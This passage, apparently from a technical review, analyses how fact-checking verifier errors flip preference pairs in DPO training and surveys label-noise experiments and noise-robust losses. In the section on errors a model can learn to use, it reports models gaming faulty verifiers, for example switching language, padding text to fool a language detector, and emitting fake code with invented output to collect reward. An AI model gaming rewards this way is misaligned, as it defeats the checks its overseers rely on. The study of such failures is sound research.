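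$$s = \frac{0.70 \times 0.97}{0.70 \times 0.97 + 0.30 \times 0.35} \approx 0.87, \qquad f = \frac{0.70 \times 0.03}{0.70 \times 0.03 + 0.30 \times 0.65} \approx 0.10, \qquad J \approx 0.77.$$

Sampling error in the audit makes $J$ uncertain. The confidence interval for the share of correct rejections runs from 55% to 75%, and $J$ would be 0.72 at the low end and 0.82 at the high end.

### A worked example

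For example, if two responses have 20 claims each, with 16 true in one and 14 true in the other, their true precisions are 0.80 and 0.70. The verifier's expected scores are 0.716 and 0.639, so the expected gap is 0.077, or about one and a half claims. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.104, which is larger than the expected gap.

The number of accepted claims in each response is the sum of two binomial variables, one for its true claims and one for its false claims. Working through every combination gives exact probabilities. These flip rates, and the others below, are calculated from stated assumptions rather than measured in a training set.

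The verifier gives the two responses equal scores 14.4% of the time. It ranks them correctly 69.7% of the time and in the wrong order 15.8% of the time, so 18.5% of the untied pairs are flipped. The table shows the effect a gap threshold would have.

| Observed gap required | Pairs kept | Flipped among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap above zero | 85.6% | 18.5% |
| At least 0.10 | 58.0% | 12.0% |
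| At least 0.20 | 17.6% | 4.6% |

A normal approximation comes within one percentage point of all these figures. The stricter threshold removes about 95% of the flipped pairs, but it also removes about 76% of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a flipped pair harms training, which this calculation does not measure.

The order is much less reliable with fewer claims. A precision of 0.70 is impossible with five claims, so the next table also includes a true difference of 0.20. The figures for 50 claims come from a corrected normal approximation.

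| Claims in each response | True precisions | Ties | Flipped among untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 6% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.80 and 0.70 | 6% | 10% |

When the true difference is 0.10, each response needs about 90 claims for the flipped share to fall below 5%. The effect of a threshold also depends on the number of claims. Among five-claim responses, every untied pair has a gap of at least 0.20, so a threshold of 0.20 removes only ties. Among 50-claim responses with precisions of 0.80 and 0.70, the same threshold keeps only about 4% of pairs, nearly all of them correctly ordered.

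### Two verifiers with the same J

The next table returns to the responses with 16 and 14 true claims out of 20 and changes the verifier.

| Verifier | $s$ | $f$ | $J$ | Flipped among untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rates, 70% of claims accepted | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 18.5% |
| Audit rates, 43% accepted, as in biographies | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 28% |
| Accepts half of all false claims | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 36% |
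| Never rejects a true claim | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 7% |
| Never accepts a false claim | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 22% |

The third row uses the false support rate of about one half that Zheng and colleagues measured for VeriScore on a different benchmark. Combining that rate with the audit's $s$ is only an illustration, but it nearly doubles the flipped share. Understanding why the two measurements disagree is therefore more useful to a pipeline's designer than making either one more precise.

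The verifiers in the last two rows have the same $J$, yet the one that rejects true claims flips three times as many pairs. Most claims in these responses are true, so a verifier that errs on true claims has more chances to err. If most claims were false, the other verifier would flip more pairs.

*Rate or Fate?* reports that false acceptances are often more damaging than false rejections in reinforcement learning, even at equal $J$. The two results are compatible because a verifier that never rejects a true claim may order individual pairs well and still train a model to make certain false claims, if the verifier always accepts them.

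### Errors that both responses share

The calculation so far assumes that every label is independent, but two answers to the same prompt often make the same claims. If both give the same birthplace in the same words and the verifier wrongly rejects it in both, both scores fall by one claim and their order stays the same.

Suppose 12 of the 16 true claims in the better response also appear in the worse one, and the verifier gives each repeated claim the same label both times. The expected gap is unchanged, but only eight claims in each response can now add noise to it. The share of untied pairs that are flipped falls from 18.5% to 6%.

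There is some evidence that errors on one prompt go together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems from a small Qwen model and scored them with rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. For estimating an average, eight answers with errors that correlated are worth

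$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones.

Positive correlation between errors can reduce the noise in a difference, even though it increases the noise in an average. If two scores have errors of equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is proportional to $1-\rho$. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.53 between the errors in the two precision scores would cut the share of flipped pairs to about 9%.

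I would not use Xin's correlation here, because it comes from short mathematical answers and may partly reflect the difficulty of the prompts. Xin also counts rejected true answers and accepted false ones together, but the direction of each error matters for a pair. Two errors cancel only when they push both scores in the same direction. The worst case is when the verifier rejects a true answer and accepts the false one paired with it.

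Errors that cluster inside one response have the opposite effect. Suppose the search finds an article about a different person with the same name, and the verifier uses it to judge many of the claims. The 20 labels then hold less information than 20 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.10 between the errors, the same formula gives $20/(1+19\times0.10)$, or about seven independent claims. If the errors cluster separately in each response, the share of flipped pairs in the example rises to about 31%.

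### Errors tied to style or topic

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, separate random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if, once we know whether the response is correct, it has nothing to do with the question or with any other feature of the response. It is systematic if it depends on such a feature, for example the format or a keyword. The distinction matters to the arithmetic because systematic errors can give the two responses different values of $s$ and $f$. The expected gap becomes

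$$q_1 - q_2 = (s_1 - f_1)\,p_1 - (s_2 - f_2)\,p_2 + (f_1 - f_2),$$

and its sign no longer has to match that of $p_1 - p_2$.

Godbole and Jia found verifiers more likely to reject supported claims that depart from the source's wording. If the more factual response paraphrases heavily and the verifier therefore accepts 70% of its true claims instead of 87%, its expected score drops to 0.58, below the less factual response's 0.639. A drop to 77% would be enough to erase the expected gap. For false support to erase it, the verifier would have to accept about 36% of the false claims in the less factual response instead of 10%.

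Adding claims now flips a larger share of pairs, because the extra claims average out the random error but not the bias. By a normal approximation, about 71% of the untied pairs are flipped with 20 claims in each response, 80% with 50 and 95% with 200.

A gap threshold does not help either. At 20 claims, requiring a gap of at least 0.20 raises the share of flipped pairs from 71% to about 86%, because the bias produced most of the wide gaps.

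Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports such a reversal between two models. On the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge built on Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge's $J$ was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and it was especially prone to accept Gemma's wrong answers.

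Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points, because the correction divides by $J$. Two samples from one model should differ less in style than samples from two different models, so reversals this large are probably unusual within training pairs.

### Responses of different lengths

Precision is a fraction, so the verifier's expected score does not depend on the number of claims, but the score is noisier when there are fewer claims. Suppose a five-claim response has four true claims and a 50-claim response has 35, which again gives true precisions of 0.80 and 0.70. If the verifier wrongly rejects one true claim in the short response, its score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, below the long response's expected score of 0.64. The verifier flips about 32% of the untied pairs, compared with 10% for two 50-claim responses.

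Among samples with the same true precision, those with few claims are therefore more likely to get the highest and lowest scores. Pipelines that pair the highest-scoring sample with the lowest will select these noisy scores disproportionately, and the large score gaps will make these pairs look the most convincing.

### The widest of many gaps

The worked example used two responses chosen before they were scored. A pipeline that draws ten samples and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring chooses them by their observed gap, so it favours pairs in which scoring errors happened to widen that gap.

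If ten responses each have 20 claims and a true precision of 0.75, the verifier's random errors at the audit's rates give each score a standard deviation of about 0.073. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 0.23, although the responses are equally precise. The average gap is 0.17 with five responses and 0.40 with 200. A threshold of 0.20 that looked strict for a pair fixed in advance would therefore accept many pairs selected for the widest gap, even when the gap comes only from verifier error.

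Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula. They study systems that propose several revisions of their own instructions and keep the one that scores best on a small test. Suppose the observed scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, and real differences account for a share $h^2$ of their variance. If both are normally distributed, the best of $K$ scores overstates its true value on average by

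$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. An error common to all candidates can raise or lower the winning score but cannot change which one wins. In a gap it cancels altogether. The lowest score errs by the same amount in the other direction, so the widest gap is too wide by twice the expression.

How much this matters depends on how far the samples really differ. The following figures again assume ten responses of 20 claims each and an average precision of 0.75.

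| Standard deviation of true precision | Average widest observed gap | True difference behind it | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.22 | about 2% |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.03 | about 25% |

In the first case, picking the extremes exaggerates the gap but almost always gets the order right. In the second, where the model's true accuracy varies little between samples, a quarter of the chosen pairs are flipped and many of the rest are ambiguous. The average gap exceeds 0.20 in both cases. A gap threshold therefore does not determine the flip rate, and a designer would need to know the true spread among samples to calculate it.

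Hu and Tang tested their formula on instructions rewritten by Qwen models. They picked the rewrite in each batch that scored best on a few test items, then scored it again on separate items. When they used 16 items to choose, the winner's real advantage over its batch was 1% to 51% of the measured advantage, depending on the setting. The predicted ratio of real to measured advantage was off by 0.064 on average when they assumed normally distributed effects, and by 0.034 when they used the actual distribution. The normal version overestimated the scores' reliability when a few rewrites were disastrous, which could also happen with sampled answers.

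New test items remove this bias on average, but the claims in a response are fixed, so there are no new ones to score. Running the verifier again on the same two responses resamples only the part of the error that varies between runs, such as unstable extraction. If the verifier misreads a passage the same way each time, the second score will contain the same mistake.

Experiments with general-purpose reward models, which score overall quality rather than factuality, suggest that training on extreme pairs can work poorly. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Mistral models with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 5 to 200 samples per prompt. Win rates on a standard test of instruction following did not improve steadily with more samples, and some models got worse. Using a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean reward worked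 better than using the lowest-scoring one.

The inflated gap is one possible reason, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this. They found that the extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss and suspected overfitting, which could happen even if every pair were ordered correctly.

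## Experiments that corrupt the training labels on purpose

Researchers reverse a known share of labels they treat as correct, train a model on the result and measure how much worse it becomes, because the flip rate alone does not show how much harm the flipped pairs do. The main experiments used summaries, dialogue, mathematics and code rather than factuality pairs, so only some of their results apply here.

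### The weight of a flipped pair

The weight $\sigma(-h)$ in the DPO gradient acts differently on correct and flipped pairs. If the model favours the more factual response by the same amount in two pairs, but the second pair's label is flipped, the margin $h$ is positive for the first pair and equally negative for the second.

| Size of the margin | Weight of the correct pair | Weight of the flipped pair | Ratio |
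|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

The ratio is $e^{h}$, with $h$ taken from the correct pair, so flipped pairs gain influence as the model learns the true order. If 20% of the pairs are flipped, they supply 20% of the total push at the start of training and about 40% once the margin on the correct pairs has reached 1. The two pushes balance when

$$\epsilon\,\sigma(h) = (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-h), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

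At a flip rate of 20%, the balance point is a margin of 1.39. The balance point stays positive for every flip rate below 50%, so the model still learns the right order, but with a smaller margin.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The training loss is lowest when the model's odds in favour of the better response are $\big((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\big)^{1/\beta}$.

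| Flip rate | Margin at balance | Chance that the model gives the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 99% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

The first ten points of noise have almost no effect, while the last ten cause a 19-point drop. The calculation assumes that the model cannot distinguish flipped pairs from correct ones. A large model trained many times on the same pairs may memorise the individual flipped ones, in which case its margins would not settle at these values.

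Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how accurately reversed labels can be removed by deleting every pair that a partly trained model ranks against its label. They consider labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, with half of them then reversed. Even a method given the true margin $d$ of each pair would have a $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ probability of misjudging whether its label had been reversed. This probability is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3, so reversed labels are hardest to find when the margin is small.

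### Flipping labels from a gold reward model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the first label-corruption experiment on DPO, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They collected published estimates of how often preference labels disagree with a more trusted judgement. Most estimates fell between 20% and 40%, whether the labels came from crowd workers, reward models or language models acting as judges. Nobody had yet measured how noise at these rates affected the trained model.

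They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. The model they trained was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. For each prompt it wrote eight responses, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A much larger model, T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, served as the gold reward model. Gao and colleagues trained it on human preferences and then treated its scores as the truth, so they knew the correct order of every pair. They corrupted these orders in three ways:

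- Random noise reverses each pair with the same fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise makes a reversal more likely when the gold scores are close. The chance that the better response wins is $\sigma$ of the gold score gap divided by a constant, and a larger constant gives more reversals.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's gold score and ranks the pair by the results.

Gaussian noise most resembles a fact-checker that scores two responses separately and makes independent mistakes on each.

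Gao and colleagues tuned each type of noise to flip rates from 5% to 50%, trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, and repeated each run five to ten times. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts where the gold model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, where the win rate stayed above one half. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below one half, so training was worse than no training.

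The two-response calculation gives a curve of roughly this shape, with losses of 5 to 10 points for each step between 10% and 30%, and 19 points for the last step. It predicts no change at 50%, so it does not explain why random labels did harm. One possible reason is that the model learnt accidental patterns in a finite set of meaningless labels.

The three types of noise did about the same damage at equal flip rates. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters rather than the type, but the three types are similar. Stochastic noise follows a logistic curve and Gaussian noise follows a normal one, and the two curves almost coincide when tuned to the same flip rate. In all three types, the chance of a flip either depends only on the gold gap or is constant. None of them concentrates flips on a particular style, topic or kind of mistake, as a verifier's errors often do.

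Gao and colleagues then tried two common ways to stop a model from fitting noise. Raising $\beta$, which holds the model closer to the reference, generally did not help and made results worse in some of the summarisation runs. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network's internal values that training sets to zero at random, clearly made results worse. The two-response case suggests why a larger $\beta$ does not help. At a flip rate of 20%, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance of the better response from 94% to 80%, because it weakens what the model learns from correct pairs as well as from flipped ones.

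### Filtering by confidence

Removing doubtful pairs worked better, but only for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence for each pair, $\sigma$ of the gap between its two gold scores, and kept only the pairs above a threshold, without replacing the rest. Each 0.1 increase in the threshold removed almost 20% of the data, and a threshold of 0.8 removed more than half.

With stochastic or Gaussian noise, filtering at a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate on both tasks and at every flip rate tested. Fewer than half the pairs remained, but they were better chosen. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse. With random noise, filtering did not help at any threshold.

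The next table shows where the difference comes from. It uses the setting that gave a flip rate of 20% on the summaries.

| Gap in gold score | Confidence | Chance of a flip, random noise | Chance of a flip, stochastic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 20% | 36% |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20% | 3% |

Stochastic noise mostly flips pairs with small gaps, which the filter removes. Filtering doesn't change the share of flipped pairs under random noise, because random flips are equally common at every gap.

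The filter measured each gap with the gold model's scores, which no factuality pipeline has. A real pipeline has only the verifier's scores, and a verifier error that flips a pair can also make its score gap look wide. The result shows that removing truly close pairs is worthwhile when errors concentrate among them, but not that a threshold on noisy scores finds those pairs.

### Later tests on preference data

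Moderate random noise also did moderate damage in newer experiments. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The trained model averaged 24.9% on three standard measures of instruction following when 10% of the labels were flipped, and 23.1% when 20% were. Luo and colleagues report that ordinary DPO gets steadily worse as the share of flipped labels grows. Their study and *PLC-DPO* (2026) both flip up to 30% of labels, mainly to compare noise-robust losses.

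The largest addition to the picture is that tolerance depends on the data. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a bound for a family of losses that includes DPO. In their model, the internal representations of the training examples form two clusters with opposite correct preferences, and training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, the model ranks nearly all new examples correctly as long as the flip rate satisfies

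$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster holds together. The term $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant, so the formula gives no actual limit for a given dataset, but it does show what the limit depends on. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 shrinks the subtracted term by a factor of 2.7. Loosening the clusters from $\gamma = 2$ to $\gamma = 0.2$ makes it 5.5 times as large.

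Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or do not fit a given persona. Accuracy fell at different rates on different datasets, in line with the theory. They measured whether the model ranks new examples correctly, which is easier than writing better answers.

Factuality pairs are probably among the less favourable cases for this result. Two biographies of one person, sampled from one model, may differ in only three claims out of 20, and the wrong claims are different for every person. Such pairs may have little in common for a model to learn beyond a general tendency to be cautious or to state what it knows well. Factuality training may therefore tolerate less label noise than experiments on cleanly separated preferences suggest.

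### Noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning

Experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards come closer to factuality training in one way, because an automated verifier supplies the labels. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The verifier keeps scoring new answers as the model changes, whereas an ordinary DPO dataset is fixed before training starts.

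Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. They used 374 problems, each with three tests that run the program and check its output. In the main experiment, for each group of answers, they inverted all the test results with a chosen probability, so that the best answers in an inverted group looked worst. They used the correct tests to score the trained models on 90 other problems.

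The model trained without noise scored 0.890. Flip rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, 25% lowered it by 1.4 points, and 30% by 2.0. Performance dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a safe level of noise.

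Inverting a whole group negates every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average push is $1-2p$ times the clean one, which is the factor $J$ for a verifier whose two error rates both equal $p$. At $p = 0.2$, the average push keeps its direction and 60% of its strength, which explains the tolerance.

Errors on single answers did more harm. The table shows Qwen3 8B's best scores when Plesner and colleagues applied a 10% error rate in four ways.

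| What each flip inverts | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean tests) | 0.900 |
| All results for a group of answers | 0.891 |
| One test's result for a group of answers | 0.893 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 |
| One test's result for one answer | 0.854 |

The last two settings had only two runs each, but results from a second model, GLM4 9B, also placed group errors above single-answer errors. The headline result, almost no loss at 20%, comes from the setting least like a fact-checker misreading the evidence for one claim in one response. The last row is the closest to that kind of error.

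Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time training returned to a problem in these runs, so a problem judged wrongly on one pass would often be judged correctly on the next. By contrast, a flipped pair in a DPO dataset stays flipped on every pass.

Other models tolerate less noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a standard test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of mathematics questions, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Gupta and Joshi also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the literature may understate how much verifier noise harms other models.

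### Errors that a model can learn to use

All the noise so far was random with respect to an answer's content. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared it with systematic errors, which occur whenever an answer has a certain feature. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. With a correct verifier, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to 90%. Egashira and colleagues then built specific faults into the verifier and tracked both the reward it gave and the models' true accuracy.

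Random errors and systematic rejection of correct answers both mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and kept improving. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen learnt to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

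Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was more damaging. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Because almost every answer then earned full reward, training stalled below the accuracy reached with a correct verifier. In another version, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it but continued to calculate sensibly, and its accuracy levelled off. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the word was "python", because the model wrote what looked like program code followed by an invented output.

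The effect of each trigger word depended on the behaviour that came with it. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a correct verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. Phrases that were common at the start of training and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value faded away during training and did little harm.

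The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it produced worse models. The one-sided errors probably trained the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A verifier whose errors tend to favour one kind of answer can therefore be worse than a less accurate one whose errors are balanced.

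Using a correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing the collapse required a correct verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger in most cases.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a less extreme pattern. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong mathematical answers and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer to the same question. This made $J$ 0.75 for the first group of formats and 0.35 for the second. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over six tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it, although a theory of purely random errors would predict slower progress, since both values of $J$ are well above zero.

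This experiment used only one small model on one task, but it is a useful warning for preference training. The label errors were moderate in number, depended on form and did not change, like the errors in a dataset that a verifier has labelled once.

### False support against false rejection

*Rate or Fate?* trained models to write code and found false acceptances more damaging than false rejections at equal $J$. Gupta and Joshi report that its final score was 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. That 1.4-point difference is small next to the loss that both kinds of error caused.

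Experiments with actual verifiers support the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics, once with a rule-based checker and once with a small language model as judge. The table gives average scores over the six tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
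| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

The judge was worse every time, and for the Llama model it was worse than no training. The direction of the errors doesn't fully explain this, because the language-model verifier also made more errors of both kinds. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that on one set of problems the rule-based checker rejected 10% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language-model verifier rejected 16% of right answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones.

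Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the program tests with a judge model that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its true score peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller judge accepted were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run and graded only the answers of the model it was training, so the comparison cannot separate the judge's quality from the model's.

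Their own attempt to vary the two error rates separately does not settle the question either. For each group of answers, they randomly decided whether to reject every correct answer and, separately, whether to accept every wrong one. If they did only one of these, all answers got the same score and the group provided no training signal, much like a tie in preference data. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal unchanged, whatever effect the two kinds of error have in real verifiers.

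False rejection may also be more harmful for factual claims than for sums. A model whose correct sum is rejected in one format can write the same answer in another. But if a search never finds support for a true but obscure fact, the verifier will reject it however it is worded, and the model can raise its score only by leaving it out. Egashira and colleagues similarly note that training cannot improve a model in a subject area where the verifier rejects every answer. Training with a verifier that mostly errs by rejection, as VeriScore did in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, may therefore lead a model to avoid little-known subjects rather than invent things about them.

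### From injected noise to factuality pairs

The pattern of damage should carry over most directly. Damage is small at low flip rates and rises steeply as the rate approaches one half. Most of the flip rates calculated for independent claim errors, from about 4% to 28% of untied pairs, would fall in the range where Gao and colleagues found that damage grows slowly. However, their win rates cannot be converted into factual precision, and a model with a few hundred million parameters may not respond to noise as a current one does.

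Gao and colleagues used the same T5-XXL model as the gold standard for setting the correct labels and for judging the result. According to estimates they collected, reward models trained on the Reddit summaries disagreed with people on 21% to 27% of pairs, so a run with no injected noise probably contained many pairs that people would have ranked the other way. The experiment still measures how well training transmits a fixed standard through noisy labels, but the win rate could not reflect any harm done by the gold model's own mistakes. Similarly, if a factuality pipeline trains and tests with one verifier, and that verifier always accepts a certain false claim, the test will count the claim as correct.

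The largest difference is that verifier errors can share a cause. Random flips pull the model in conflicting directions and partly cancel, while flips with a common cause pull it the same way. Suppose the more factual response paraphrases its sources heavily in 10% of pairs. The verifier flips 71% of those pairs, the rate calculated earlier for such a bias at 20 claims per response, and 10% of the rest. The overall flip rate is only 16%, which looks safe on Gao and colleagues' curve. But if the model can recognise the heavily paraphrased responses, the training pushes within that group balance at a margin of −0.9, so the model learns to prefer the less factual response there, and more pairs of the same kind would reinforce that preference.

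There is little direct evidence on how DPO handles such errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer than most papers to providing it, because it chooses which pairs to flip using a small, randomly initialised model that takes features of the pair as input. Gupta and Joshi mention related work on preference learning in which feature-dependent noise badly damaged a noise-robust method, and a method without that protection often did better.

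DPO on a fixed dataset offers some protection that reinforcement learning lacks. The verifier doesn't score new answers during training, so the model cannot learn by trial and error that a phrase always earns a high score, as the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments did. It can still learn such a phrase if the phrase is already common among the chosen responses. Many pipelines also sample new answers from the trained model, score them with the same verifier and train again. This kind of error can spread further in each round, and a flip rate measured on the first round's pairs would not reveal it.

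## Loss functions that allow for wrong labels

Gao and colleagues found that holding the model closer to its reference did not protect it from flipped pairs. A more direct remedy is to build the chance of a wrong label into the loss. The usual starting point is the random-flip model, in which each pair's true order has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being reversed, whatever the two responses contain. If $\sigma(h)$ is the model's probability that the chosen response is better, its probability of seeing the recorded order is

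$$(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(h) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-h).$$

The exact-likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of this expression. The two best-known alternatives are weighted combinations of the DPO loss for the recorded order, $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$, and the DPO loss for the reverse order, $\ell(-h)$.

### Smoothing and debiasing

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed label-smoothed DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note:

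$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(h) + \epsilon\,\ell(-h).$$

The cDPO loss is the expected DPO loss for someone who believes the recorded order is correct with probability $1-\epsilon$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives it in another way. The loss is a weighted sum of two logarithmic losses and, because the negative logarithm is convex, it is an upper bound on the exact-likelihood loss.

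In plain DPO, the weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(-h)$. Differentiating the smoothed loss gives

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-h) - \epsilon\,\sigma(h) = \sigma(-h) - \epsilon.$$

The weight is zero when $\sigma(h) = 1-\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this happens at a margin of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. At larger margins the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin.

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Call it $\tilde\ell$. It has to satisfy two equations, one for each true order:

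$$(1-\epsilon)\,\tilde\ell(h) + \epsilon\,\tilde\ell(-h) = \ell(h), \qquad (1-\epsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-h) + \epsilon\,\tilde\ell(h) = \ell(-h).$$

Solving them gives debiased DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \tilde\ell(h) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(h) - \epsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

The reverse order has a plus sign in cDPO and a minus sign in rDPO. Anyone copying a formula should check this sign, because the smoothed loss has also appeared in print under the name rDPO. The weight on a pair is now

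$$\sigma(-h) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon},$$

which never falls to zero. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it stays above 0.125, and at $\epsilon = 0.3$ above 0.75.

The table compares the losses at $\epsilon = 0.1$ for a model that already favours the truer response by a margin of 3. A flipped pair therefore has a recorded margin of −3. The last column gives the average when 90% of labels are correct and 10% are flipped, and a positive value means the loss pushes the model towards the true order.

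| Loss | Weight on a correct pair | Weight on a flipped pair | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| cDPO | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| rDPO | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Only rDPO reproduces the average push of 0.05 that DPO would give with clean labels. It pushes harder than DPO on the flipped pair, but its extra weight on the more numerous correct pairs more than makes up for this.

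That balance holds only on average. In the same example, the rDPO loss is −0.33 for a correct label and 3.42 for a flipped one, and their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is the clean value of 0.05. The difference between them is $h/(1-2\epsilon)$, so the estimate gets noisier as the margin grows. The loss also has no lower limit, so a large model that sees the same pairs many times can memorise each recorded order, including the flipped ones, and keep lowering the loss by widening every margin.

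Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data to reach the same error bound. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate $\epsilon$ of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. The proof assumes that $\epsilon$ is known, that the model has a simple log-linear form and that the reference model's responses cover the relevant features well. It includes no matching result for plain DPO on noisy data, so it does not show that rDPO is better there.

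### First tests of the two losses

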